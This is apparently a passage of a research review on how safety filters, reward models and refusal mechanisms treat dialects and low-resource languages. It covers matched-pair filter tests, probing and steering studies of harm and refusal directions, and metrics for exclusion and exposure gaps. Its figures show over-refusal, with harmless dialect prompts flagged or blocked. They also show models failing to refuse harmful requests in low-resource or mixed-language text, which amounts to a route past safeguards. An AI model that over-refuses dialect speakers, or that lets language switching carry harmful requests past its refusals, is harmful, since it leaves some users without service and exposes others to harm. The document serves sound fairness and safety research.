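When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same keyword, most of the gaps shrank and some reversed, so vocabulary explains part of the difference. But the tweets in the two dialects were about different things, so neither 2019 study could fully separate how people wrote from what they said. Matched pairs, which put the same message in both dialects, are better for separating the two.

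### The same prompts in six kinds of English

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues published a test of filters for image generators that used matched pairs. They took 2,216 toxic prompts and 2,400 harmless ones in standard English, 4,616 in total, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in five dialects. They then ran all six versions through three filters:

- NSFW-T, an open classifier based on a small language model
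- LatentGuard, which measures how close a prompt is to a list of harmful concepts
- OpenAI's moderation tool

The table shows the share of prompts each filter flagged. It leaves out harmless prompts for OpenAI's tool, which flagged at most 0.3% of them in any version.

| Version | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, toxic | LatentGuard, harmless | LatentGuard, toxic | OpenAI, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
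| Standard English | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singlish | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T's false-alarm rate nearly tripled in Chicano English, a variety influenced by Spanish, and doubled in AAE. In one AAE example, the toxicity score for a description of an unmade bed and an open laptop rose from 0.07 to 0.69, above the filter's threshold of 0.5. The false-alarm rate hardly changed in Indian English and fell by half in Jamaican English.

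NSFW-T's selectivity (here, the share of toxic prompts flagged minus the share of harmless ones) was 56 points in both standard English and AAE, but the filter flagged more toxic and harmless prompts in AAE. AAE speakers would therefore see twice as many of their harmless prompts blocked. In Chicano English, selectivity fell to 32 points.

LatentGuard's selectivity was higher in African American English (AAE) than in standard English, at 44 points compared with 33. Kim and colleagues describe it as over-flagging toxic prompts in dialect, but a filter is supposed to flag toxic prompts. AAE speakers did face more false alarms, at a rate of 8.1% compared with 3.8% in standard English.

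OpenAI's tool made the opposite mistake, catching a smaller share of toxic prompts in dialect than in standard English. The share fell by 3.1 percentage points in AAE and 4.6 in Jamaican English, relative drops of about 10% and 15%. The tool's low catch rate in standard English is less alarming because more than a third of the "toxic" prompts asked for cartoon characters, logos or political content, which a general moderation tool may not be meant to block.

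The tool also missed more toxic prompts in dialects of two other languages. Its detection rate was 7.7 points lower for Bavarian than for standard German, and 2.5 points lower for Egyptian Arabic than for Modern Standard Arabic.

### How the typo control works

The researchers used the typing-error control mentioned earlier to test whether the filters reacted to dialect only because it looks unusual. They carried it out in four steps:

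1. They used CLIP, a model that links text and images, to turn the standard prompt and its dialect version into embeddings. They then measured the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
2. They replaced, deleted or swapped random letters in the standard prompt and measured how similar the result was to the original.
3. If the misspelled prompt was still too similar, they raised the error rate. If it had moved too far, they lowered it. They repeated this until its similarity was within about 0.005 of the dialect version's.
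4. They ran the filter on the misspelled prompts and averaged the results over five sets of random errors.

The effect specific to dialect is then

(dialect rate − standard rate) − (typo rate − standard rate).

The standard rate cancels out, so the control really compares how often the filter flags dialect with how often it flags equally distant misspellings.

For Chicano English, dialect raised NSFW-T's false alarms by 28.2 points, while typos lowered them by 0.1, a difference of 28.3 points. The difference for AAE was 16.8 points. This is strong evidence that NSFW-T's false alarms aren't a general reaction to garbled text.

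The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's tool. AAE lowered its detection of toxic prompts by 3.1 points, and typos alone lowered it by 1.2. Jamaican English lowered detection by 4.6 points, and typos alone by 2.8. So more than a third of the drop in AAE, and most of the drop in Jamaican English, could be a reaction to unfamiliar text of any kind.

One weakness of the control, described earlier, is that typos can damage the words a filter relies on. Typos made NSFW-T catch 3.8 points fewer toxic prompts, which raised the adjusted effect of AAE to 20.2 points from the measured 16.5. CLIP is also a different model from the one inside NSFW-T, so two prompts that CLIP places equally far from the original may not be equally unusual for the filter.

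### What machine-made dialect leaves open

The control can't separate the effects of dialect grammar from those of the slang GPT-5.4 often added. In one Chicano English example, GPT-5.4 added "all glowing and stuff" to a harmless prompt about a passenger train, and the prompt's NSFW-T score rose from 0.15 to 0.93. No native speakers checked the prompts, so it isn't clear how often Chicano English speakers would write this way. A tester could find out whether the slang matters by removing it and keeping the dialect grammar.

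The Chicano English prompts with the most false alarms also differed most from their originals. The harmless ones had an average similarity of 0.61 to the standard versions, hardly more than the 0.56 for two different standard prompts on the same topic, so GPT-5.4 had clearly changed much more than a few grammatical features. Most of the content seems to have survived, though, because the images generated from the two versions were very similar (0.88, against 0.65 for different prompts on the same topic).

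Its instructions also required it to preserve the specific terminology of the toxic prompts, but not of the harmless ones. The toxic Chicano English prompts stayed much closer to the originals, at 0.90. Some of NSFW-T's loss of selectivity could therefore come from freer rewriting of the harmless prompts.

Kim and colleagues argue from the Indian English results that filters penalise the features of marginalised dialects rather than unfamiliar grammar in general. The results for toxic prompts are weak evidence for this, because the Indian English versions were nearly identical to the originals (0.97) and gave the filters little to react to. The harmless prompts are more informative. They changed about as much in Indian English as in Singlish, but NSFW-T's false alarms rose by 0.1 points in Indian English and 5.7 in Singlish. But NSFW-T raised fewer false alarms in Jamaican English than in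 standard English, which doesn't fit a simple account based on social identity.

### Safeguards inside an image generator

The effect of dialect also depends on where a safeguard operates. Without safeguards, the image generator in this test, Stable Diffusion 1.4, produced about equally toxic images from all six versions.

One safeguard, PromptGuard, adds a learned safety instruction to the embedding of the user's text. It pulled the image noticeably away from a harmless request 20% of the time in standard English and 40% to 50% of the time in the dialects. The rate was 40% even in Indian English, which had barely changed how often the text filters raised false alarms. Another safeguard, Safe Latent Diffusion, steers the image while the generator produces it, and did this less than 1% of the time in standard English and in each dialect.

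These rates come from an automatic measure of how well each image matches its request, so they could include blurred or rearranged images as well as censored ones. The user would still get a worse image in any of these cases.

### Does training on dialect close the gap?

The researchers retrained a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T on different mixtures of standard English and dialect, keeping the total amount of data the same. They divided the test prompts into 12 groups, one for each combination of language variety and harmless or toxic content. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

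| Standard English in training data | Accuracy on the worst group | Average gap in false alarms, points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.2% | 11.5 |
| 99.5% | 84.6% | 5.2 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| One-sixth, with equal shares for the dialects | 99.95% | 0.0 |

The filter trained only on standard English was right 95% of the time on average, which hid its poor accuracy on the worst group. Its dialect errors were all false alarms. Training on about 40 dialect prompts, spread over five dialects, was enough to correct them. That is about 1% of the training set, which had about 4,150 prompts.

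When only 0.5% of the data was in dialect, showing the filter those few examples more often raised its accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.8%. This improvement is uncertain, because accuracy varied widely from run to run.

The result supports the idea that a lack of dialect examples causes false alarms, but the task may have been too easy. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect for both training and testing, so the filter may have learned that model's habits. The harmless prompts also had a distinctive style, full of photographic terms such as "35mm lens" and "film grain", while the toxic prompts came from a different collection. A filter could score almost perfectly by recognising that style. Relying on style would also explain the false alarms, since rewriting prompts in dialect sometimes removed the photographic terms. In one Chicano English prompt, "indoor candid food portrait" became "inside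 the house". Testing the retrained filter on harmless versions of the toxic prompts, written in the same style, would show whether it had learned to recognise harm.

The experiment also tells us little about why OpenAI's tool misses toxic prompts in dialect, because the retrained filter almost never missed any.

### Newer filters and harmless look-alikes

More recent filters still have trouble separating harm from text that merely resembles it. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open filters in 11 languages on hateful statements that contained no slurs and harmless ones that looked hateful, such as a person quoting an insult to condemn it. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, which builds safety systems.

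In English, the three newest filters flagged between 26% and 61% of the harmless look-alikes. The best of them, PolyGuard, had an 87% chance of rating a random hateful statement above a random harmless one. On a comparable measure, individual human annotators scored 99%. In Hindi typed in Latin letters, all three filters scored 54%, barely better than guessing. A larger version of one filter did much better than a smaller version in most languages, but not in this one. All three filters were designed to screen requests to chatbots, so testing them on hate speech from social media is somewhat unfair.

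Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters both raise false alarms and miss harm because they judge vocabulary instead of what a message does. The image-prompt results fit this only partly. Dialect changed the results of all three filters, but no filter clearly made both kinds of error more often in the same dialect.

### Bias in the signals used for training

Developers also use classifiers to help choose which text a chat model learns from and which answers its training rewards. A classifier's bias against a dialect can therefore enter the model during training.

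Developers use automatic filters to remove low-quality or toxic web pages from training data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 of these filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove AAE than the English associated with white Americans. They also examined the list of banned words used to clean C4, a large collection of web text. Filtering with this list cut the number of documents identified as AAE by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the whole collection shrank by only about 8%. In the AAE text that remained, sentences that omit "is" or "are", a feature of the dialect, were much less common than before.

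Some of this filtering was useful, because the list also removed text that AAE speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped. The document counts are also rough, because AAE speakers who checked a sample found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents that the software had identified as AAE. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

The reward models that score candidate answers influence refusals more directly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. In standard English, the models gave the better answer the higher score 78% of the time on average. After a rule-based program converted the prompts and answers to AAE, the average fell to 74%. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

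The mistakes could encourage either unsafe compliance or over-refusal. One reward model gave the higher score to a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but to an answer that supplied a number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Another model scored answers to an owner who asked where to have a sick dog put down. The question stayed the same, but a sympathetic reply scored higher when the answers were in standard English, and a flat refusal scored higher when they were in AAE.

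All 17 models also scored the converted AAE answers lower than the standard ones, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But results were mixed for human-written text. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets, nine models scored AAE higher, six scored standard English higher and two had no clear preference. Tweets are an unusual test for a reward model because they aren't answers to prompts, but the contrast suggests that unnatural conversion caused some of the lower scores. In earlier checks, AAE speakers had rated part of the conversion method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

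The reward models also preferred replies in standard English when the question was in AAE. Users might not object, since AAE speakers in a study cited by Mire and colleagues rated a chatbot that used AAE as less desirable than one that used standard English.

Neither study tested whether the bias persists in a finished chat model. The chat models that were tested refused prompts in African American English only slightly more often than prompts in standard English, so later training may correct some of the bias, or the bias may have little effect on refusals.

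Emotion classifiers, which companies use for tasks such as monitoring well-being and screening job applicants, show a similar bias. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested several on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. The labels for tweets with many AAE features came only from African American speakers of the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of these tweets and 25% of the others. GPT-4o mini wrongly detected anger nearly three times as often in the AAE tweets and missed joy four times as often.

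Only three annotators spoke AAE, and about a quarter of the AAE tweets were labeled by just one of them. The tweets weren't matched pairs either, so differences in content may explain some of the gap. Dorn and colleagues also found that AAE features involving profanity, including the use of "his ass" for "him", were more strongly linked to the emotion labels from classifiers and from people who didn't speak AAE than to those from AAE speakers. Much of the false anger may therefore come from a few familiar swear words rather than from AAE grammar.

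## Do models miss the harm or fail to act on it?

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba that it would refuse in English, it may have missed the harm or detected it and answered anyway, and the user can't tell which from the reply.

The two failures need different remedies. A model that misses the harm has to learn more about the language and how people express harmful aims in it, while one that detects the harm but doesn't refuse may only need to be adjusted to refuse more readily in that language.

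Asking a model to restate a request in English shows whether it can read the words, but a model can translate a request correctly without treating it as dangerous. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for signs that they detect the harm. This requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the researchers study open models, mostly small ones, and the results may not hold for the largest commercial assistants.

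### Directions and angles

Researchers usually look for these signs with probes, which are simple classifiers that work from a model's activations. To build a basic probe, a researcher averages the activations for many harmful requests and subtracts the average for many harmless ones. The result is a *direction* that points from harmless towards harmful. The probe scores each new request by how far its activations extend in that direction.

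Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the English harmless average is (1, 1) and the harmful average is (4, 5), the direction is (3, 4). *Cosine similarity* measures how closely another language's direction lines up with it:

cos(a, b) = (a · b)/(‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in a and b and adding the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The table compares three invented languages with English.

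| | Direction | Length | Cosine with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 |
| Language A | (4, 3) | 5 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Language B | (4, −3) | 5 | 0/25 = 0 |
| Language C | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5/5 = 1 |

In language A, harmful and harmless requests differ in nearly the same direction as in English. In language B, they differ as much as they do in English, but at a right angle, so a score based on the English direction would not separate them at all. In language C, harmful requests would score higher than harmless ones on the English direction, but the gap would be only a fifth as large as in English. If the model refuses only above a fixed score, it might refuse very few harmful requests in language C.

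### Do languages share a refusal direction?

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated a direction for each of 14 languages from translated harmful and harmless prompts. They call each one a *refusal direction* because moving a model's activations along it changes how often the model refuses. The directions were roughly parallel across languages. Gemma 2 failed to refuse 58% of harmful Yoruba requests. Adding the English direction to its activations reduced this to 28%, and reduced the share in most other languages to zero.

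If languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain why models refuse less in some of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart outside English. In their plots, the two groups form separate clusters in English but lie closer together in other languages. The harmful requests that the models answered lie between the two groups.

Their measurements support this only partly. They used the *silhouette score*, which is close to 1 for well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Llama 3.1 scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. It separated the two kinds of request better in Yoruba than in German by this measure, yet it failed to refuse 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

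Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) repeated the method on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

Only Belarusian had a direction close to the English one. At the layer where Ivanova compared them, the cosine between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01, so they were almost at right angles. Adding the English direction still lowered the share of requests that the model failed to refuse, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The angle between a language's direction and the English one was therefore a poor guide to whether adding the English one would affect behaviour.

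Part of the explanation may be that the directions line up at different layers. Bashkir came closest to English around layers 35 to 40, but Ivanova compared the languages at layer 30. Adding a direction also tests only whether the model refuses when given that signal, not whether a Bashkir request produces the signal by itself.

The directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik had almost no reliable effect on refusals, even in those languages. They may have been noisy. The method leaves out harmful prompts that the model shows little sign of refusing, so the remaining Tajik prompts were probably unusual. Ivanova also used machine translation and checked it using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, so some prompts may have lost their meaning.

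### Evidence that the harm is there

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to measure separately whether models recognize harm and whether they act on it. They extended the prompts from Wang and colleagues to 23 languages and tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models received 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in each language.

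They counted refusals to measure action. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages. In six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba), they refused only 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.9% of harmless ones. Selectivity, the gap between these two rates, was 34 points in the low-resource languages and about 87 in the high-resource ones.

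To measure recognition, they calculated a harm direction from the high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. A random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time in most languages, and much more often than chance even in the worst cases, including some where the model rarely refused. Ifebi and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what their probes detected and what the models refused.

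However, harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses anything that scores above 5. In English, harmful requests score around 8 and harmless ones around 2. In Khmer, harmful requests score around 4 and harmless ones around 1. A probe with its threshold at 2.5 would separate harmful from harmless Khmer requests almost perfectly, but the model would refuse hardly any of the harmful ones.

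### Strengthening the signal

If the scores are too low but still in the right order, a correction shouldn't need much new data. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier labelled a request harmful, they added the harm direction to the model's activations as it wrote its answer. When it labelled a request harmless, they reduced the harm signal to limit over-refusal. They didn't change the model's weights.

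The table gives averages over the six low-resource languages, some of them calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Harmful refused, before and after | Harmless refused, before and after | Selectivity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% | 15.3 → 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% | 60.1 → 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% | 26.6 → 41.5 |
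| Average | 43.9% → 67.2% | 9.9% → 12.7% | 34.0 → 54.5 |

The intervention closed about half of the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages in how often the models refused harmful requests, without a large increase in over-refusal. AdaSteer, an existing method, made the models refuse 52.8% of harmless requests when given the same examples, and its selectivity was only 6.8 points.

The target-language examples mattered most for Llama. Without them, its selectivity fell to 19.0 points, worse than with no intervention. For Qwen and Gemma, a classifier trained only on high-resource languages achieved most of the improvement.

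The classifier had missed the harm in 94% of the requests that Gemma still failed to refuse. For Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of such requests, but the model didn't refuse them even with the stronger signal. This kind of failure was especially common in Amharic, where it occurred on more than half of all harmful requests.

That result looks like a failure to act, but confusion could also explain it. Aziz and colleagues classified each answer only as a refusal or a non-refusal, so off-target answers counted as failures to refuse. Before the intervention, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful Amharic requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, which suggests it understood little of what it read.

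### Does the intervention prove a failure to act?

The study's title overstates its evidence. Aziz and colleagues conclude more cautiously in the text that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. The models might still recognise harm only weakly in these languages. A model that only partly understood a request might well give it a lower harm score.

The intervention doesn't rule this out. It strengthens the model's harm signal from outside, and the model then refuses more often. This shows that the refusal mechanism still works in Khmer or Sinhala when the signal is strong enough. The original problem could therefore be a weak signal, which is as much a failure to recognize the harm as a failure to act on it.

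The absolute refusal rates are also slightly too high. People checked 600 of the judge model's labels and agreed with 92.5% of them, but in 32 of the 45 disagreements the judge had wrongly labeled an answer a refusal. The recognition scores don't depend on the judge, so this error doesn't affect them.

Another group reached nearly the opposite conclusion about recognition. In August 2026, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using translations that native speakers had corrected. They measured how much of the English harm signal survives in each language:

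retained share = 100 × (r_English · r_other)/(r_English · r_English)

where r is the harmful average minus the harmless average in each language. In the example with two numbers, language A retains 96%, language B retains nothing and language C retains 20%.

In 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, the retained share was under 10%. In half of the combinations it was negative, meaning that harmful requests scored slightly lower than harmless ones along the English direction. The exception was Swahili in Llama, with a retained share of 27% and a cosine of 0.46. That cosine shows substantial similarity, because two random directions in 4,000 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

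Oppong and colleagues also adapted each harmful prompt to the local culture, and these versions produced almost the same directions as the literal translations, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95. They take this as a sign that models encode the concepts without connecting them to refusal. But they subtracted the same harmless average from both versions, which makes the two directions more alike whether or not the model recognises the harm.

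The two studies' results conflict, even though both tested Llama and Qwen models in Amharic and Swahili and examined neighbouring layers in Qwen. Harm scores separated the requests in Aziz and colleagues' study, while the English direction hardly registered them in Oppong and colleagues' study. The prompts may explain the difference. Aziz and colleagues took blunt harmful instructions from some collections and ordinary tasks from another, whereas Oppong and colleagues used questions from the Do-Not-Answer collection. Aziz and colleagues also based their direction on ten languages instead of English alone.

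Even a retained share of zero wouldn't prove that a model had missed the harm. The model could represent harm in a direction that the English score doesn't detect, as with language B in the example. A refusal mechanism tuned to English might then be unable to use that information. Oppong and colleagues measured activations, not answers, so their results don't show how often the models failed to refuse.

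### A probe can pick up wording too

A probe may separate harmful requests from harmless ones by their style. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on several datasets, including AdvBench for harmful requests and Alpaca for harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues also used AdvBench and Alpaca.

A probe trained on these collections was 99.5% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the AdvBench requests with something benign, keeping the sentence structure. The probe classified only 20.6% of these benign requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the figure rose to 96.0%, so the probe had relied heavily on how AdvBench phrases its instructions.

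Probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, which suggests the task didn't require understanding harm.

This criticism applies less strongly to the study by Aziz and colleagues. Their direction came from high-resource languages and still worked in Khmer and Sinhala, so it can't have depended only on English spellings. But it could have depended on other features that survive translation, such as the bluntness of the commands or the general topic. Comparing harmful prompts with their harmless twins would be a better test.

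Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, used such twins to study Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and major Indian languages. With 100 pairs in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, they found that the harm directions were nearly parallel in the middle of the network, with a cosine of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. But the direction's length was 37 in English and only 22 to 25 in the others. Sarvam therefore resembles language C, though its harm direction loses much less strength.

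Adding the harm direction at every step while the model wrote its answers led the model to refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with 4% of the harmless ones. A random change of the same size produced refusals in only about 13%. This is good evidence that the direction has a specific effect on refusal, but it comes from one model designed for these languages. Models with little Hindi or Tamil in their training data might represent harm less clearly in those languages.

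### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Anyone who argues that models recognize harm but fail to act on it assumes that a model can represent harm separately from its decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested this assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by examining activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request.

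At the end of the request, the model's activations for harmful requests it answered were close to those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the full prompt, they were closer to those for harmless requests it answered. The activations seem to reflect harm at the end of the request and the coming response at the end of the prompt, so a model can register harm and still fail to connect it to refusal a few tokens later.

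Zhao and colleagues then added a question about whether the user's request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". When they moved a harmless request's activations in the harm direction, the answer tended to change from "No" to "Certainly". When they moved the activations in the refusal direction, the answer usually stayed "No". This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that changing the harm signal changes the model's stated judgment.

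The refusal half of the test is harder to interpret. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction may have pushed the model towards that word regardless of its judgment. In an online reply to a question about this, Zhao and colleagues said the name "refusal direction" is mainly functional, since the direction seems to work by prompting words associated with refusal.

Later tests have only partly confirmed the results. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), changing the harm signal reversed 33% of a Qwen model's judgments. A first test reversed 23% of Llama's, but a repeat with better controls reversed none. In a comparison of four models, refusal appeared to depend on harm in two, on broader moral content in a third, and on something unclear in the fourth. *HARC* (2026) shows that the angle between harm and refusal also changes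 from layer to layer within a model, and is widest in Llama's late layers.

These results complicate the names researchers give to directions. Wang and colleagues call the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts a refusal direction, while Aziz and colleagues call almost the same calculation a harmfulness direction. Aziz and colleagues used activations from the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly reflect the coming response. The score from Aziz and colleagues may therefore mix recognition of harm with a weak tendency to refuse. Repeating their test with activations from the end of the user's request would help separate the two.

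### Which words count in a mixed sentence?

Most of this research concerns requests written entirely in one language, but Banerjee and colleagues studied sentences that mix languages. They used *attribution scores*, which estimate how much each word in a request contributed to the model's output. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in small steps from a blank input to the full request and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word at each step.

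In one Hindi–English example, the most important harm-related word had a score of 0.92 in English, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its Hindi equivalent in the mixed version scored 0.33. To compare many sentences, Banerjee and colleagues ranked the words by importance and calculated

loss of importance = 1/(rank in English) − 1/(rank in the mixed sentence).

A word that drops from first to fourth place loses 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, while one that drops from fifth to eighth loses only 1/5 − 1/8, or 0.075. The measure therefore mostly reflects changes among the few most important words.

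Harm-related words lost the most importance when a model gave a harmless answer in English and a harmful one in mixed language. Their importance changed little when both answers were harmful or both were harmless. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that mixing languages makes the model overlook these words and therefore give harmful answers.

The model's decision to answer could also have caused the drop in attribution scores, rather than the reverse. Attribution scores explain a particular output, and in the cases with the largest drops, the two outputs were completely different. A word that names the harm matters a great deal to a refusal because it is the reason for refusing. It may matter less to an answer that complies, which also depends on every other detail of the request. The scores could therefore fall even if the model had fully recognized the harm. This would also explain why they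 hardly changed when both outputs were of the same kind.

Another problem is that a model may split a Hindi word written in Latin letters into more tokens than its English equivalent, which could spread the word's importance across them. Each token would then rank lower even if the whole word mattered as much as the English one.

To test for a cause, a researcher has to change something and see whether the answers change. Banerjee and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier by translating only the most toxic words of an English question. That produced far fewer harmful answers than mixing languages throughout the sentence, so a loss of attention to those words can't be the full explanation. Attribution scores also can't show whether a model missed the harm or registered it without refusing, since a word could have little influence on the answer in either case.

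### How far does this apply to mixed language and dialect?

For whole languages, the evidence best supports an explanation between missing the harm and failing to act on it. Models often contain some information about harm in languages where they rarely refuse, but the signal is weaker than in English and may not be strong enough to trigger a refusal. In the languages they know least, the information may be missing or in a form that the refusal mechanism can't use. How much each problem contributes also depends on the model, as the different remaining failures in Gemma and Qwen show.

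Applying the weak-signal explanation to mixed sentences is an inference. If it holds, putting the harmful part of a request into the weaker language should lower the request's harm score more than translating the instruction does. That would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that refusals fell more for some models when the harmful content was translated. But Ifebi and colleagues propose that switching languages disrupts refusal through a separate mechanism. Researchers could compare these explanations by measuring harm scores for every version of a request and of a matching harmless request.

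A weak signal seems less likely for a dialect that shares most of its vocabulary with the standard language. The closest evidence is a further test by Aziz and colleagues, using harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages of Indonesia. Their intervention raised refusals from 6% to 68% in Qwen, from 15% to 89% in Gemma and from 16% to 60% in Llama.

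The models evidently could refuse many of these requests when the harm signal was stronger. But the results combine all five varieties, so they don't show whether the signal was weaker in colloquial Indonesian than in formal Indonesian. Adding the harm direction to every request, without using the classifier, raised refusals by another 2 to 4 points, but this test included no harmless requests, so it couldn't measure over-refusal.

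## Who is harmed when refusals depend on form, and what helps?

A model or filter that judges requests by their form can harm people by refusing or flagging their harmless requests (*exclusion*) or by letting harmful content through (*exposure*). Haq and Saldías draw a similar distinction and point out that the same people can suffer both.

Exclusion harms the person asking, but when a chatbot fails to refuse a harmful request, the victims are often other people. If it helps a scammer write convincing messages in Yoruba, the likely victims are other Yoruba speakers. Serious cases have already occurred on social media. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 Amnesty International report that found Meta's moderation systems had failed to deal with posts targeting the Tigrayan community during the conflict in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms amplified them.

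### Measuring the two harms

Treat every refusal or flag as a "positive". The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is then the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, and the *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful ones. For dialect speakers d and standard speakers s,

exclusion gap = FPR(d) − FPR(s)

exposure gap = TPR(s) − TPR(d)

Both gaps are positive when dialect speakers are worse off. On matched pairs, they are the same as form gaps. In real traffic, the two groups may ask for different things, so a gap between groups isn't always caused by form.

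Overall accuracy can hide both gaps, as in this invented test:

| | Harmful requests | Refused | Harmless requests | Refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 500 | 380 (76%) | 500 | 10 (2%) | 870 of 1,000 |
| Dialect | 100 | 60 (60%) | 900 | 90 (10%) | 870 of 1,000 |

The system is right 87% of the time for both groups, but it treats dialect speakers worse on both kinds of request, with an exclusion gap of 8 points and an exposure gap of 16. Overall accuracy is equal only because most of the dialect speakers' requests are harmless, and the system judges harmless requests more accurately. If half of their requests had been harmful, accuracy for dialect would have been 75%.

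Giving both groups the same mixture of requests helps, but equal accuracy can still hide different harms. Suppose half of each group's requests are harmful. A system that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones is right 87.5% of the time, and so is a system that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. If the first pair of rates applies to one group and the second pair to another, the first group gets more harmful answers, while the second has more harmless requests refused.

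When a study compares many languages, the best and worst results will differ by chance even if the system treats every language alike. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with a true error rate of 10% in each. The best and worst differed by an average of 9.2 points with 100 test cases per language, and by 4.6 points with 400. They recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance would produce. For the filter PolyGuard, the gap in false alarms was 12.3 points, about what chance would produce, but the gap in missed hate was 39.3 points, about three times the 12.7 expected by chance.

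### Why people judge speakers by form

In the Book of Judges, the Gileadites ask men crossing the Jordan to say "shibboleth" and kill those who can't pronounce the "sh". Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, use the story to introduce *linguistic profiling*, or judging people by how they speak instead of what they say. They also describe a well-known housing experiment in which one caller phoned the same landlords in standard English, African American English and Chicano English. In mostly white areas, the caller got far fewer appointments when using either non-standard dialect.

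Sociolinguists study attitudes toward dialects with the *matched-guise* technique, in which listeners rate speakers of different languages or dialects. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They inserted a tweet in African American English (AAE) or standard English into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the AAE tweet and 0.2% after the standard one, the natural log of the ratio is about 0.69. A positive average over many tweets means the model associates the word more with AAE than with standard English.

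The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4's top adjectives included "intelligent" and "ambitious". When only the dialect signalled race, its top adjectives included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also matched speakers of African American English (AAE) with less prestigious jobs. In mock trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used AAE and 62.1% of those who used standard English.

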